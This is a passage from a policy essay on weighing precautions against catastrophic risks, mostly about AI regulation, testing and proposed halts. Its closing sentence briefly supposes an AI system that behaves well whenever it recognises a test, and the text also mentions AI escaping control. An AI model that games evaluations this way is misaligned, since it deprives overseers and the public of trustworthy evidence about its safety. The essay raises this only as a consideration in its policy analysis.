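A government that could prevent only one catastrophe should prevent catastrophe 1. But the best choice overall is to prevent 2 and 3 but not 1. A government that started with the most valuable project and kept adding the next best would start with 1, so it would never reach this combination.

Small dangers can use up the budget too, as Pinker fears. If society would pay 2% to prevent each of many catastrophes, and each costs 1.5% to prevent, it should prevent only 17 when η is 2 and six when η is 4.

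Martin and Pindyck also applied their rule to seven real dangers, using figures they call rough. With η at 2, the amounts society would pay to prevent each danger on its own add up to 46% of consumption, but it would pay only 34% to prevent all seven together. Every project passes the ordinary test, yet the rule leaves out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. Society would pay 4.8% of consumption to prevent the climate catastrophe alone, and doing so would cost 4%. But when the project is added to the five the rule includes, it raises the fraction's numerator by 3.4% and its denominator by 4.2%. With η at 4, the rule includes the climate project but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck regard η as something policymakers choose, so better science alone wouldn't settle which dangers to prevent.

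So even when a claim passes every filter and its remedy, considered alone, is worth the cost, a government may still be right not to adopt the remedy. On this point, the practical version of the objection succeeds.

The model is harder to apply to extinction. Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into lost consumption by multiplying the share of people killed by five, so a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people counts as a 17.5% loss. On that scale, killing a fifth of humanity is as bad as losing all consumption. A total loss also has infinite weight in their formula, which leads back to the result that Nordhaus rejected in the asteroid case.

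The benefit of removing one extinction risk depends on which others remain. Suppose that two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everyone. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and then removing the other raises it from 50% to 100%, so the second project achieves more than the first. If each danger has only a 1% chance, the difference is negligible. The projects still compete for the same money, however.

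Two other results favour modest measures. The ordinary test works well when projects are small and there aren't too many of them. And partly reducing a danger is worth more than a proportional share of the value of eliminating it. With η at 2, a society that would pay 40% to eliminate a danger would pay 25% to halve its likelihood. The practical objection is therefore strong against expensive attempts to eliminate every danger on a list, but weak against studying them all and taking cheap precautions.

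### Proportionality and the price of precaution

Hopster's rule of proportionality does not specify when a precaution is proportionate to a threat. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* divides proportionality into two more exact requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a measure not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the cheapest of the consistent measures. Steel adds that comparing costs must not become an excuse for endless delay.

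Manson complained that a principle can both require and forbid the same remedy. Requiring consistency rules out such remedies. A plausibility threshold doesn't guarantee consistency, because the harm from a precaution may pass the threshold too. Steel's example is preemptive war, such as the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

A general halt to AI development faces a similar difficulty. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If the fears of some experts are enough to justify a halt, they may also be enough to forbid a halt that would let those states build it first. Supporters of a halt need either a standard of evidence that the danger from AI meets and the danger from halting does not, or a halt that also covers authoritarian states. Requiring companies to report accidents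 doesn't raise this problem, because nobody has a plausible account of how the reports would cause a catastrophe.

The philosopher Christian Munthe calls what people lose by being careful the price of precaution. It includes the benefits they give up, the money they could have spent on something else, and any new risks they create. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Amodei gives a personal example of what delay can cost: his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. (Amodei also runs a company that would lose a great deal from a halt.)

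Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, points out that carelessness has moral drawbacks, as precaution does, so a responsible decision has to balance the two. He rejects the theologian Hans Jonas's absolute ban on risking the extermination of humanity, because every option carries some slight risk of it. Munthe applies the idea to space technology in his lecture slides *The Price of Precaution* (2015). The technology might one day save people from a large meteorite, so abandoning it could be dangerous, but pursuing it could absorb unlimited resources and achieve nothing.

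Munthe thinks that harms may deserve more weight than benefits of the same size. Most people would see an important difference between betting a modest sum on a coin toss and betting everything they own, even though both bets are fair. But he doesn't say how much more weight harms should get, so his account doesn't determine how much people should give up to prevent them. He also includes the option of delaying the decision to learn more, which a simple choice between acting and not acting leaves out.

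### A ladder of responses

Shue's condition that prevention must not cost too much is easier to meet if people have cheaper options than a ban. The following ladder runs from the cheapest response to the most expensive. The last column is a judgement about what would make each response reasonable:

| Response | Who bears the cost | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the argument | A few researchers | A claim that doesn't contradict well-tested science |
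| Fund research | Taxpayers and donors | A partial mechanism, or concern among informed people |
| Require monitoring and reporting | Companies | Early signs of the danger that companies can observe |
| Require outside testing | Companies, which face delays and must reveal secrets | A pathway to disaster that testers can examine |
| Block particular work | Its developers and their customers | Test results or accidents that implicate that work |
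| Halt the whole field | Everyone who would have benefited | Strong evidence that narrower measures would fail and that a halt would work |

The story about aliens and weather satellites doesn't get past the first row, and it takes a minute to read. For loss of control over AI, we have a partial account of how it could happen and have observed several of the preconditions, which is enough to justify research, reporting and testing. Serious disagreement begins with the last two rows.

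**Research.** In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on the day of its release (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter asks only for the ability to slow down, though newspapers could easily describe it as a call to do so. This is a fairly modest request, because governments could develop the tools and never use them.

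**Monitoring and reporting.** California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The case for these laws doesn't depend on a high probability of extinction, because the reports would be useful even if AI never did anything worse than break into computers.

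**Outside testing.** At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei's November proposals would go further by making testing compulsory. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the most advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Companies would also have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do voluntarily.

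**Blocking particular work.** Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he would require a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. An earlier Anthropic draft obtained by Politico set a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A regulator could apply such a rule without having an opinion about the risk of extinction.

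Amodei also proposes making companies wait before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one, and suggests 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, and has postponed training its next model from November to January.

These waits might achieve less than they appear to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated their effect using a model of how quickly AI could improve itself. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain a year or two. The exact figures depend on an uncertain model, but the reason for the short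 delay is plausible.

None of Amodei's proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Stanton reports that federal legislation had largely stalled, and that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to make AI a priority. Trump could veto what they pass.

Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, but the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks nothing less is enough. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He argues that both speeds are too fast and the driver needs to stop.

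Häggström is right if the car is near the canyon, but the critics dispute that it is. The comparison also leaves out the other companies. A company that stopped alone would give up its influence over the rest, while a treaty that stopped them all would need a way to detect cheating. The tools that the July letter asks for would help detect it, so people who want a halt have a reason to support that less demanding request first.

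### Evidence the public can inspect

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose burdensome restrictions partly on democratic grounds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government must be able to explain to the public why it is limiting people's freedom, and should not limit it on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The explanation matters more when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would harm the people and companies that build on them. If the government justified the restriction with a forecaster's unexplained 10% estimate, those people would have no reasoning to examine or dispute.

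This is a strong objection to banning something on the basis of a survey. It also applies when a company asks people to trust alarming results that it keeps secret. But it supports reporting and outside testing, because these produce evidence that people outside the companies can inspect.

A supporter of restrictions can answer that building AI also affects people who never agreed to the risk. Munthe's version of precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with a dangerous activity, and he notes that societies already restrict freedom to prevent risks to others, as with traffic rules and drug safety laws. A drug company, for example, has to show that its product is safe enough. The comparison holds only in part, because a clinical trial can show that a drug is reasonably safe, but nobody knows what test would show that a very capable AI system will never escape control.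 A demand for such proof could therefore become a permanent ban.

The other answer is that waiting for public evidence may use up the last chance to act. Whether this justifies a halt depends on how likely the danger is and how likely the evidence is to come too late. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a halt would cost 100 and certainly prevent it. A study costing 1 unit would reveal whether the danger is real. The expected costs are:

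| Chance that the danger is real | Carry on regardless | Halt now | Study first, with time to act | Study first, with an even chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 100 | 6 | 28.5 |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 21 | 111 |

At 5%, studying first is best even if the results may well come too late. At 20%, studying is still best if there is time to act on the results, but halting now is slightly better if there is an even chance that there won't be. So the fear of being too late is a good reply for someone who can show that the danger is fairly likely and that warning signs would come late. It isn't a reason to halt every activity that might end in disaster. (Anyone who raises the cost of the catastrophe to a trillion units can make halting win in both rows, but that is Pascal's mugging again.)

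The table also makes the choice look starker than it is. A halt that lasts only until the study is finished would cost less than 100 units, which is the best argument for waiting periods. Governments could also announce in advance which test results or accidents would lead them to block a model. The public could then dispute the rule before it took effect, and officials wouldn't have to start debating it during an emergency. A rule based on test results would work badly for a system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test, because the results meant to trigger the block would never appear.
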